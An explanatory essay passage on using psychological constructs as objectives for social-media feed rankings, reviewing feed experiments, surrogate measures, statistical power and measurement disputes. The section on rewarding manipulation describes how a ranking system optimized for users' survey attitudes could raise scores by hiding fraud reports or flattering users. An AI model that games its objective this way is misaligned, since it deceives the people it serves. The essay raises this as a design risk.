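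These changes in feeling were small, which limits what the null results can rule out. If each point of animosity added 0.1 points to support for undemocratic candidates on a 100-point scale, a 3-point drop in animosity would reduce that support by only 0.3 points. Responses to this question usually vary so much that a study would need nearly 100,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. The trust game experiments are less open to this objection because they changed feelings much more.

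*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* found no evidence that an actual conversation with a supporter of the other party about their perfect day improved any of nine outcomes related to democratic accountability.

### Which outcomes moved together in the megastudy

Jia and colleagues took their variables from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). Its organizers chose the 25 treatments from 252 ideas submitted by academics and practitioners. Of these, 23 reduced partisan animosity, by as much as 10.5 points out of 100, but only six reduced support for undemocratic practices and only five reduced support for partisan violence.

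With so many treatments, the team could check whether those that worked best on animosity also worked best on other outcomes. Medical statisticians do something similar when they pool trials of many drugs to see whether the drugs that improve a surrogate most also save the most lives. The table gives the correlation, across the 25 treatments, between the effect on animosity and the effect on each other outcome. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the second effect that the first accounts for.

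| Other outcome | Correlation with effects on animosity | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 | 53% |
| Social distance from the other party | 0.71 | 50% |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 0.60 | 36% |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.56 | 31% |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.45 | 20% |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 | 6% |
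| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 | 0% |

The team asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners to forecast the results, and both groups' forecasts implied higher correlations, about 0.5 for both undemocratic practices and violence. But 25 treatments is a small sample for estimating a correlation. For undemocratic practices, the correlation of 0.25 has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.16 to 0.59, so the experts may not have been far off. The interval for violence, about −0.41 to 0.38, excludes their forecasts.

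Some treatments show how an objective based on animosity could go wrong. In one, participants were told that the news media profit from division and that most Americans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of it. This treatment reduced animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study, but also increased support for undemocratic practices. An algorithm that selected messages by their effect on animosity would have ranked it near the top. Another treatment, a video about countries where democracy had collapsed, reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but increased support for partisan violence by 2.3 points. The most conservative Republicans accounted for that increase, possibly because the video included footage of the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021.

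The treatment that most reduced support for undemocratic practices, by 5.8 points, was telling people how few of their opponents support such practices. Designers who mainly want to protect democratic norms might do better to base the objective on a different construct, such as how accurately a post portrays the other party. This is speculative because the megastudy's participants did not use a feed.

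The best evidence for animosity as a surrogate is the correlation of 0.56 with support for undemocratic candidates. The four treatments with the largest effects on animosity significantly reduced that support, but each lowered animosity by at least 9 points, while Piccardi and colleagues' feed experiment on X shifted feelings by about two. The two treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic candidates also seem to have worked mainly through something other than animosity, because their effects on that support did not match their effects on animosity.

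### What could still justify targeting animosity

One answer to these results is that animosity is bad regardless of its effect on democracy. *Political Polarization and Wellbeing* cites research in which prejudice against political opponents exceeded prejudice based on race, religion or gender, along with evidence that polarization harms social trust. The experiments are consistent with part of this answer. People in Broockman and colleagues' studies became more comfortable with their opponents, and in the megastudy, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to reduce distrust of people in general. A platform that values this comfort and trust for their own sake doesn't need a surrogate. It should then judge a reduction in animosity by its value to the people involved and not advertise it as a defence of elections.

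In *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023) find little evidence that polarization directly erodes democracy, but they think it probably makes governing harder by discouraging compromise and weakening agreement on facts. The experimental evidence on this is mixed. Broockman and colleagues found no effect on support for bipartisanship, but the megastudy linked lower animosity to less opposition to it.

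Animosity may also do its damage slowly. Years of hostility might change which news people follow or who runs for office, and a few minutes of a trust game could not undo that. Testing this would require a large change in animosity that lasts, which neither of the studies above produced. When Voelkel and colleagues surveyed some of the megastudy's participants again two weeks later, the treatments' effects on animosity had shrunk to about a third of their original size. Stray and colleagues' feed experiment lasted six months but barely changed polarization. *Third Time's the Charm?*, a paper on the program of an April 2026 conference, addresses the problem with three treatments that each last several weeks. The program describes the design but not the results.

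Surveys that follow people over time can cover longer periods, though they can't separate causes as cleanly. Some of their evidence suggests that polarization weakens support for democratic norms. But according to Druckman and colleagues, one such association from the Trump years became very small once researchers added data from the Biden years.

Most of this research is American, and the United States may be unusual. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment by Harteveld, Berntzen and colleagues (2026) in nine democracies. The team told some participants that supporters of their favourite party and their least-liked party have a lot in common, then asked them to list at least three similarities. In six countries, feelings toward supporters of the least-liked party warmed by 3 to 10 points out of 100, although the American change narrowly missed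 statistical significance. Across all nine countries, participants who did the exercise were less inclined to avoid their opponents or approve of discrimination against them. They were also more supportive of universal suffrage and of the opposing party's right to stand in elections. Support for aggression, satisfaction with democracy and intention to vote did not change.

Berntzen told the University of Bergen that the study shows a clear causal relationship and that too much polarization is dangerous, but the results for individual countries are more complicated. In Britain, Poland, Germany and Sweden, attitudes to both opponents and the political system improved somewhat. The United States and Italy showed little improvement, and some attitudes in Italy got worse. In Brazil, feelings toward opponents did not warm, yet support for undemocratic norms fell slightly. If that is more than chance,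 listing similarities can affect support for norms by some means other than warmth, which Prentice's criteria exclude. The same may have happened in countries where warmth did rise. The study is therefore a good reason not to assume that the American results apply everywhere, but a weaker reason to credit warmth with the improvements.

Even a proven effect on attitudes would not show that a platform protects democracy, because survey answers about undemocratic practices are also a surrogate. Druckman and colleagues point out that democracies usually erode through the actions of people in power, and that voters may back an undemocratic candidate because the only alternative is someone whose policies they strongly oppose. The claim that a platform protects democracy by reducing animosity therefore depends on feelings changing attitudes, attitudes changing votes, and votes changing what politicians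 do.

### Combining several short-term measures

If no single surrogate captures enough of a treatment's effect, several together might. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, show how to combine them. The method uses two sets of data. An older set records short-term measures and the long-term outcome for the same people. A newer set comes from an experiment and has only the short-term measures. Researchers use the older data to predict the long-term outcome from the short-term measures and background characteristics. That prediction is the surrogate index:

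index = E[long-term outcome | short-term measures, background].

They then compute the index for everyone in the experiment and compare the averages of the treatment and control groups.

On the discussion site, the long-term outcome might be the number of exchanges a user completes in a year. Last year's records might show that, among users who have lived in the city equally long, each additional point of trust is associated with 0.2 more exchanges, and each additional monthly reply to a stranger with 0.5 more. If a new feed raises trust by 0.06 points and replies by 0.1 a month, the index rises by 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.062. Within weeks, the owners could predict about 62 extra exchanges a year for every thousand users.

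The prediction is correct under three assumptions:

- Assignment to the old or new feed is random, or as good as random once the researchers account for background characteristics.
- The feed affects exchanges only through the short-term measures in the index. This is Prentice's last condition again, applied to a whole set of measures.
- The relation between those measures and later exchanges is the same in the experiment as in the older records.

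Adding measures makes the second assumption more plausible, because each can cover another route. If the owners worry that the feed hides warnings about scams, they can include reports of fraud. They also need background characteristics. Without length of residence, they would attribute to trust some exchanges that residents complete because they know more people, and the index would overestimate how many exchanges a more trusting newcomer will complete.

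Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job-training experiment in California that had tracked people's employment for nine years. With data from only the first year and a half, they could have used their index to estimate the program's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. This was a favourable case, because early employment is closely related to later employment. Feelings about a political party are much less closely related to the survival of a democracy. Democratic breakdown is also rare and happens to countries, so there are no records of thousands of individual cases from which to learn an index. Researchers could realistically predict, at most, something individuals do, such as voting for a candidate who refuses to accept defeat.

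The site's owners are in a better position, because exchanges are common and easy to count. They could keep a random 5% of users on the old feed for a year, then compare the actual difference in exchanges and fraud reports with the index's prediction. One accurate prediction would support using the index for similar changes. After a few dozen experiments, they could do what the megastudy did and check whether the changes that raised trust most also added the most exchanges. Alternatively, they could use one of the statistical formulas for selecting a proxy from past experiments.

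## Whether the system can move the construct, and whether the change can be detected

A feed that optimizes for trust will not increase bicycle sales if it doesn't change users' trust. The owners of the discussion site therefore also need to find out whether the feed affects trust, how large the effect is, and whether they can detect an effect of that size with the number of users they can survey. Even if the feed raises trust by a worthwhile amount, the survey may be too noisy to show it, and the owners then couldn't tell whether the feed had worked.

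### Traits, states and responsiveness

Some constructs are traits, which stay much the same for years, and others are states, which can change within an hour. Annoyance at a post is a state. Trust in strangers is closer to a trait, because it comes from people's upbringing and years of dealings with others. A feed can probably change states easily, but the change may be gone by evening. Many constructs are a mixture. For example, feelings about the other party fluctuate from day to day around a fairly stable level.

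Influence is easiest to show right after exposure. University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized* describes a 2026 experiment in which 1,000 Americans stated their beliefs on six topics, saw feeds of three posts, and stated their beliefs again. Ranking posts by approval from a person's own political side led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any other ranking the researchers tried. The experiment shows that ranking can influence beliefs within minutes, but not whether the influence lasts until the next day.

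Health researchers need to know whether patients are getting better, so it matters how well a questionnaire detects change. COSMIN, a panel that sets standards for health measures, calls this responsiveness. *Systematic review of measurement properties of methods for objectively assessing masticatory performance*, a review of chewing tests, quotes the panel's definition as the ability "to detect change over time in the construct to be measured". *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness* treats it as a form of validity that applies to changes in scores instead of single scores. A big jump in scores is therefore not enough to show that a measure is responsive. If the site put a banner reading "our users are honest" above its trust survey, the scores might rise without any change in trust.

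The owners of an AI objective need to know whether the feed can change the construct and whether the questionnaire can detect the change. Responsiveness in this broader sense is how far the measured construct moves, relative to noise, when the system's behaviour changes.

The noise in one person's answers is large. *Cultural Adaptation and Measurement Properties of the Iranian Version*, which tests a questionnaire on nurses' attitudes, gives a common formula for the smallest change that researchers can detect in an individual:

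smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SD × √(1 − ICC).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how closely two sets of answers from the same people agree when nothing has changed. With an ICC of 0.8, the smallest detectable change is 1.24 standard deviations of the scores, about forty times the effect of a typical feed experiment, so no one could tell from a single user's answers whether a feed had affected that user. Averaging over many people reduces the noise, but only in proportion to the square root of their number.

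### How many people a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false positive. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²,

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations needs about 17,400 people per group.

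Surveying people both before and after the change reduces this number, because many of the differences between people already existed. If the two answers have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply n by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 reduces 17,400 to about 6,300.

| Effect (standard deviations) | People per group, one survey | People per group, with a baseline correlated 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 250 | 90 |
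| 0.10 | 1,570 | 570 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 | 56,500 |

The effect size in the first row is roughly that of the effects on animosity in Jia and colleagues' mock feed. The effect size in the fourth row is close to what researchers have found on real platforms over several months.

Traits are harder to change than states, but small changes in them are easier to detect because people's earlier answers predict their later ones well. By contrast, if a mood correlates only 0.3 with its own baseline, measuring it beforehand reduces the required sample by just 9%.

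The site's survey reaches 2,000 users a month. To detect an effect of 0.05 on trust without a baseline, the owners would need about 12,560 answers, which would take more than six months. With a baseline they would need only 4,520 people, but each would have to answer twice, so the survey would still take about four and a half months. When the number of answers is limited, asking everyone twice helps only if the correlation between people's first and second answers is above roughly 0.71.

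### Ten days on X

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues tested whether changing people's exposure to hostile political posts changes how they feel about the other party. GPT-3.5 marked each of the eight variables from Jia and colleagues' codebook as present or absent in every political post, and the team flagged posts that had at least four. This threshold treats all eight variables as equally important, so in principle a post that endorsed partisan violence but showed none of the others would not be flagged.

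Participants installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed on X as it loaded. After three days with the ordinary feed, the treatment groups had seven days with an altered one. One experiment, completed by 727 people, moved flagged posts down and cut exposure to them by 91% compared with its control group. The other, completed by 529 people, inserted flagged posts that X had recommended to participants on the same political side, and increased exposure by 23%. The table gives the differences from the control groups on scales from 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for the final survey.

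| Measure | Less exposure | More exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, final survey | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The final survey, taken the day after the experiment, showed no significant effects on emotions. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects found in the feed surveys were probably short-lived, as one would expect of a state. But the final survey may also have been too coarse to detect a modest change, because people reported how often they had felt various emotions, whereas in the feed surveys they reported how angry they felt at that moment.

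The effects on warmth lasted at least until the final survey, but the estimates are imprecise. From a pilot with 70 people, the team calculated that it would have a 95% chance of detecting effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. The margins of error in the results imply that the chance was only slightly better than even. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than two degrees. Still, if reranking had no effect, two independent experiments would both give significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 attempts. The results are therefore good evidence that reranking affects warmth, but much weaker evidence of how much.

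The participants were also unusually exposed to the treatment. The team excluded people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those it screened, and told the rest to use X every day in a browser. They spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X. The effect is probably smaller for people who use X only occasionally and see little political content.

### Five rankings on three platforms

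The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues shows how hard it is to study small effects from outside a platform. More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, 17,095 installed the browser extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and qualified for the final sample. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey. Recruitment cost over $400,000, and the team believes it used up the capacity of the American consumer research industry for a few weeks.

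The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists ten primary outcomes but leaves the entry for the smallest detectable effect blank. Readers can calculate this effect from the standard errors that Stray and colleagues later published. The table shows the pooled results for the outcomes in the main surveys, in standard deviations. It has seven rows rather than ten because the team merged two outcomes into one index of user experience, asked about negative emotions only in the feed, and measured time on the platforms directly.

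| Outcome | Effect | 95% confidence interval | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 | 0.034 |
| User experience | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 | 0.034 |
| Well-being | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 | 0.053 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.020 | −0.015 to 0.055 | 0.050 |
| Belief that opponents support violence | 0.018 | −0.035 to 0.071 | 0.076 |
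| Empathy with the other party | 0.012 | −0.043 to 0.067 | 0.078 |
| News knowledge | −0.024 | −0.114 to 0.066 | 0.129 |

Only two of the seven outcomes, polarization and user experience, changed significantly, but this doesn't show that the other five are harder to change. The confidence intervals for well-being, empathy, news knowledge and beliefs about opponents include an improvement as large as the one in polarization. Only the interval for support for partisan violence excludes an improvement that large.

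The test was almost four times as precise for polarization as for news knowledge. This is probably because people's feelings about the parties changed little from one survey to the next, while every knowledge quiz had five new headlines. To measure knowledge as precisely with the same quiz, the team would have needed about 15 times as many people.

With ten outcomes, there is also a considerable risk that at least one will look significant by chance. The p-value for polarization is about .02, and a strict correction for ten tests would require .005. The result for user experience meets that threshold, so the evidence that these rankings made the platforms slightly less pleasant is stronger than the evidence that they reduced polarization. But the team had predicted the fall in polarization, and it is in the same direction as the results on X.

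The five rankings used quite different methods. In the next table, the first two results columns are in standard deviations and the last two are in minutes of active use per day. An asterisk marks p < .05.

| Ranking | What it did | Polarization | User experience | Facebook time | X time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
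| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with ones that defied stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
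| Add News | Inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary of its results, acknowledges that the experiment lacked the power to tell the rankings apart. The results therefore don't show that Add News worked best. With samples of this size, the estimate for a single ranking had to exceed about 0.033 to reach significance. If all five rankings had the same true effect of 0.027, any that reached significance would have done so partly by luck, and its estimate would be too high.

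Add News also shows that designing a system to change a construct doesn't guarantee that it will. The ranking's designers wanted it to increase news knowledge, but its estimated effect was −0.089. Although the quiz was noisy, the confidence interval still excludes any gain above about 0.04.

Across all five rankings, Stray and colleagues report that daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures are worth checking because they are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings alone, and the simple average of the five estimates for X is only 0.13 minutes. The bridging rankings started about a month before the others, so they may have carried more weight, but the match is still surprisingly close.

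Participants also received a fairly small dose. They averaged about eight and a half minutes a day of active use on the three platforms, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, not phones. Some rankings did not start on Facebook until 21 October, eight days before the second survey opened. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, since it would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing posts, and users would adapt what they write to what the ranking rewards. These effects are plausible, but the experiment could not test them. Users might also learn to imitate the rewarded style without becoming less hostile.

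### A gap can close from either side

Affective polarization is the gap between how people rate their own party and how they rate the other party, so it can shrink in two ways. Suppose someone rates their own party at 80 and the other party at 40. The gap falls from 40 to 38.5 if the other party's rating rises to 41.5 or if their own party's rating falls to 78.5. People who hope for friendlier relations between the parties would value the first change. The second might mean that the rater has become less blindly loyal, or just more disgusted with politics.

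Stray and colleagues found that attitudes toward the other party improved by 0.025 standard deviations, while attitudes toward people's own party worsened by 0.028. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, and the 1.5-point fall in the thermometer gap narrowly missed the 5% threshold. Only the change in the full index, which also includes how comfortable people are having friends in each party, was significant. Combining several questions can reduce noise, but it makes the result harder to interpret.

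The split also affects comparisons between experiments. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point fall in the gap with the 2.11 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.11 degrees cover only warmth toward the other party. If about half the fall in the gap came from people cooling toward their own party, the comparable figure would be closer to 0.7.

The rankings' 1.5-point reduction closed less than 4% of the average gap, which was about 40 points. Stray and colleagues prefer to compare it with the long-term trend: the American gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so 1.5 points would undo about two and a half years of growth. They also cite a review in which one-off treatments, such as a conversation or a video, reduced polarization by an average of 5.4 points. Those effects tend to fade, whereas a platform can leave a ranking in place. A designer who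 adopts animosity as an anchor construct should expect a small, continuing effect and report the ratings of the two parties separately.

### Why the 2020 Meta experiments found no effect

Before these experiments, the best field evidence suggested that feeds could hardly change polarization. Around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta altered Facebook and Instagram feeds for large numbers of users. They tried showing posts in chronological order, limiting reshared posts, reducing content from like-minded sources and removing political advertisements, according to Stray and colleagues. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization.

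According to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the most likely explanation is that the Meta experiments tested different algorithms from the later studies. They changed the order or sources of posts, whereas most of the later rankings selected posts by their content. A chronological feed can still be full of insults, and a post from the other side can attack the reader's side. Piccardi and colleagues make a similar argument and note that earlier attempts to show people more content from the other side reduced polarization in one experiment and increased it in another.

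Some evidence from X supports this explanation. Stray and colleagues cite Gauthier and colleagues (2026), who switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds and found no change in affective polarization. The field experiments have not reproduced the benefit of chronological order that Jia and colleagues found in their mock feed, perhaps because real feeds contain a lot besides politics.

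The effect on polarization may also depend on the platform, but the data can't show whether it does. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the effect shrank from −0.027 to −0.015 and was no longer significant, which would be consistent with an effect on X but not on Facebook. When they left out only people who used X for more than five minutes a week, the effect stayed at −0.027.

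The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. A null result rules out only effects larger than its margin of error, and the effects researchers have since found are very small. Some changes to a feed have shifted polarization slightly, and others have had no measurable effect. Designers therefore need to test whether the kind of change they intend to make moves the construct.

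### The risk of rewarding manipulation

Suppose the owners trained the site's algorithm to raise each user's answer to the trust survey. The algorithm could do this by showing people honest exchanges, but also by hiding reports of fraud or by exposing users to flattery from strangers if it makes them more trusting. An objective defined on people's attitudes rewards anything that moves those attitudes in the intended direction, including deception. A system can gain more from manipulating people when the construct is more responsive.

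One reply is to optimize the content and only monitor the attitudes. Both field experiments took this approach, ranking posts by their content without adjusting any ranking to improve participants' survey answers.

The separation is not complete. If the owners try fifty versions of the codebook and keep whichever raises trust most, they are still optimizing attitudes, only more slowly. The codebook may also contain a prediction about attitudes, as Jia and colleagues' did. A content-based ranking can still target individuals. Challenging Stereotypes used people's survey answers on nine political issues to help find posts they would disagree with from sources they would otherwise agree with. That may be a good way to broaden people's minds, but it is closer to tailored persuasion than a score that is the same for every reader would be.

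Users may not notice the reranking. "You can't notice anything in terms of the reranking," Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers behind the X experiment, told Northeastern University, and 74% of the participants reported no effect on their experience. This helps in an experiment because people who don't know what has changed can't adjust their answers to please the researchers. The participants had also agreed to take part and could leave at any time. If a platform adopted such a ranking without telling anyone, users would have reason to complain that the change was hard to notice.

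Piccardi and colleagues respond that platforms already control what people see. They also found that more exposure to hostile posts made people colder toward the other party, so a feed that ranks by engagement may be changing attitudes too, without anyone having chosen the direction. This is a fair answer to the claim that leaving the feed alone would be neutral, but it doesn't justify every alternative.

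The site's owners could reduce the risk by publishing the codebook, giving each post the same score for every reader, and keeping individual survey answers out of the ranking. They should also decide in advance which results would lead them to withdraw the feed, including a rise in trust accompanied by a rise in fraud.

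## What scholars must agree on for a construct to count as settled

The owners of the discussion site chose one definition of trust and one survey, and every later test depends on that choice. If other trust researchers would have used a different survey, and the feed lowered trust on that one, the owners could hardly claim success. Designers usually guard against this by choosing a construct that scholars already accept. Jia and colleagues, for example, make finding a "well-established" construct the first step of their method. But scholars can agree about four different things:

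- the definition, or what the construct includes and leaves out
- the measure, or which questions or ratings capture it
- its causes and effects
- whether more of it is good or bad

Scholars can agree on one aspect of a construct, such as how to measure it, without agreeing on another, such as how to define it. Psychologists still argue about what intelligence is, for instance, but their tests rank people in much the same order.

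Only the first three are scientific questions. Political scientists know more than most people about how to measure feelings toward a party, but they have no special authority on how warmly anyone ought to feel. If they all think hostility is bad, their opinion should be weighed alongside the opinions of the people whose feeds would change.

### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists call the assumption that two measures capture the same thing because they share a name the jingle fallacy. Elson, Hussey and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological measures aren’t toothbrushes*, found 15 different tests called "job satisfaction scale" in a database of psychological tests, and 11 called "self-efficacy scale". Choosing one scale over another with the same name can change a result considerably. Flake and Fried (2020), in *Measurement Schmeasurement*, cite a review of research on loneliness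 and extraversion in which the correlation ranged from −0.44 to −0.19 depending on the scales, which means that extraversion accounted for between 19% and 4% of the variation in loneliness.

The jangle fallacy is the assumption that two measures capture different things because their names differ. Flake and Fried's example is grit, meaning perseverance and passion for long-term goals. Measures of grit correlate 0.84 with measures of conscientiousness, a much older construct, and psychologists still dispute whether the two are distinct.

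Both mistakes can mislead someone designing an objective. A team might read that trust makes people trade more honestly, then write a codebook for "trust" that measures whether readers believe what others write. The evidence would then be about a different construct. A team that adds both "trust" and "sense of community" to a ranking formula may be counting one thing twice.

Renaming a construct can also hide a disagreement about how to measure it. Jia and colleagues noticed that researchers measure affective polarization in very different ways, so they chose a term they considered broader, partisan animosity. But they measured it with the feeling thermometer, the usual instrument for affective polarization. The new name was at least more accurate, since they used only people's ratings of the other party.

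### Thousands of measures, few of them reused

Elson and colleagues took their title from an old joke that psychologists treat measures like toothbrushes, because nobody wants to use anyone else's. Most measures in the database indeed appear in only one or two studies, and the few used more than 10,000 times are almost all clinical, such as questionnaires for depression.

The team also checked whether researchers settle on standard measures over time, using a statistic called normalized entropy:

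fragmentation = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

where k is the number of measures in use and pᵢ is the share of uses that go to measure i. If researchers use ten measures equally often, fragmentation is 100%. If one of the ten accounts for 91 of every 100 uses and the others for one each, it is about 22%. Elson and colleagues found no fall over time, either for measures or for newly proposed constructs. In the psychology of work, according to *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025), the number of constructs has more than doubled since 2013.

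Even researchers who name the same scale may not have used it in the same way. Flake and Fried point out that researchers can total a ten-question survey in 1,023 ways (2¹⁰ − 1), because they can include or leave out each question. Researchers have scored one laboratory test of aggression in over 150 ways across 130 publications. Readers often can't tell how a scale was used. In a sample of papers from a leading journal, 40% of the 433 scales had no information about their source, and 19% had no stated number of questions. A later analysis, *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting*, found that both original psychology studies and large projects that repeated them rarely reported evidence of reliability or validity.

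Undisclosed measurement choices can make a literature look more unanimous than it is. Twenty papers may all report that a construct improved because each team picked the version of the scale that showed an improvement. Flake and Fried cite a review that found this kind of selection in research on technology use and well-being, which anyone building a well-being objective for a feed would probably consult.

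Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues (2024) defend having many measures of a construct in *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science*, a reply to Elson and colleagues. They argue that a measure has to suit the people and setting it is for, so researchers are often right to adapt one. Different theories of a construct may also need different measures, as with psychopathy. Their best example is general mental ability, which has as many competing tests as almost any construct in psychology. Results from those tests agree closely, which makes psychologists trust the construct more.

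Flake and Fried can't think of a single psychological construct with one rigorously validated measure that everyone accepts, so a designer who insisted on unanimity would have nothing to choose from. A better standard than counting scales is whether the leading measures would give the same result for the same feed. If they would, it makes little difference which one the designer picks.

### Affective polarization: whom people have in mind

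Affective polarization does rather badly by that standard. After nearly 15 years of research, political scientists mostly accept the core idea but disagree about its boundaries. Some count avoiding the other party's supporters as part of affective polarization, while others treat it as a possible consequence. If a feed makes people more willing to befriend opponents and changes nothing else, it reduces affective polarization under the first definition but not the second.

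The thermometer has a more basic ambiguity, because it asks people to rate "the Republican Party" or "the Democratic Party" without saying which members to think about. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Polarization?* (2019), James Druckman and Matthew Levendusky found that people who answer questions about the other party mainly think of its politicians, whom they dislike more than its ordinary voters. The usual question therefore exaggerates how much Americans dislike one another. Most of the measures they compared were closely related, but questions about social distance, such as how people would feel about having a friend in the other party, were less closely related to the rest.

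Suppose a Democrat would rate Republican politicians at 15 degrees on a feeling thermometer and Republican voters at 45. Asked about "the Republican Party", she says 20. A feed that hides politicians' insults might raise that answer to 25 without changing her opinion of her Republican neighbours. Whether this counts as success depends on what the designers wanted. Hostility toward opposing voters affects whom people date and where they shop and work. Hostility toward opposing politicians may affect how people vote and how much they trust the government, and it may also be a reasonable response to what those politicians have done.

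Asking about voters helps, but people may still picture voters who aren't typical of their party. Druckman, Klar and colleagues report in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization* that Americans asked about "Democrats" or "Republicans" tend to imagine committed ideologues. They overestimate how extreme and how politically involved the other party's typical voters are.

In countries with several parties, researchers also have to decide which parties count as the other side. Someone might rate her own party at 80, a large rival with 40% of the vote at 50, and a small extremist party with 10% at 10. The gap between her own party and her least-liked party is 70 points. If researchers weight the two opponents by vote share, the opponents average 42 and the gap is only 38. A feed that improved her view of the large rival would shrink the weighted gap but not the gap to her least-liked party.

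Scholars are divided over whether polarization harms democracy, as the experiments with trust games and friendships showed. They also don't fully agree that less polarization is better, because some people think coldness toward a party that threatens democratic rights is justified. A designer can still use the construct, but should define the target more narrowly, for example as warmth toward the other party's ordinary voters, and ask about politicians separately.

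### Subjective well-being: what the OECD standardizes

Well-being researchers have come closer to a shared set of measures, partly because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, promotes one. It published guidelines for national statistical offices in 2013 and updated them in 2025. The OECD (2025) divides subjective well-being into life evaluation, affect and eudaimonia. For each component, the table gives the 0-to-10 question that statistical offices should ask and shows how far official practice has converged.

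| Component | What it covers | Core question | Official practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | A considered judgement of one's life | How satisfied people are with life as a whole these days | 89% of member countries collect it |
| Affect | Feelings and emotional states | Average pain over the past seven days | Almost all countries measure some feelings, but in various ways |
| Eudaimonia | A sense of worth, meaning and purpose | How far people feel that what they do in life is worthwhile | Fewer countries ask, but nearly all that do use this question |

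The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) fixes the questions' exact wording, answer scale and order. It tells survey designers to ask them early, and never right after questions about health or money that could affect the answers. Statistical offices should report the average and the spread, along with the share of people who score 4 or below on the first and third questions in the table.

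The question about pain is new. The 2013 core module instead asked how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. The OECD (2025) still considers those questions valid, but it moved them out of the core because answers about a single day need a very large sample and because no one question can cover all of affect. It presents pain as one example of affect that works well alone, and says that pain does not stand in for the rest. An AI team that copied the core module and called the result "mood" would have missed that limit. The OECD advises against using its questions about yesterday's feelings in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people, and prefers at least 5,000. The discussion site, with its 2,000 answers a month, would only just meet the minimum.

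The practical advice to statisticians is to ask about life satisfaction if a survey has room for only one question, but this doesn't settle how a feed should weigh satisfaction against purpose. The components could easily diverge. For example, local news about a struggling school might worry readers in the evening but lead some of them to volunteer there, which they would find worthwhile.

Even the life satisfaction question has serious critics. In an objection the OECD discusses, Bond and Lang (2019) questioned whether researchers can compare averages of its answers at all. Suppose everyone in one group answers 6, while half of another group answers 4 and half answers 9. The second group has the higher average, 6.5. But if each step below 6 represents twice as much satisfaction as each step above 6, the second group is less satisfied on average. The OECD cites several rebuttals and concludes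 that the data remain meaningful because they relate to outcomes that matter for policy, such as dissatisfied workers being more likely to quit. This supports using the question as a rough guide, but it wouldn't reassure a team that wanted to trade small losses for some users against small gains for others.

### Concepts that people will always dispute

W. B. Gallie argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) that people can disagree about a definition indefinitely without any of them being confused. He imagined a championship that goes to the team that plays best, regardless of the scores. One team might excel at speed and another at accuracy, and each team's supporters think their style is what the game is really about. Both groups can give good reasons, but they have no neutral rule for weighing speed against accuracy.

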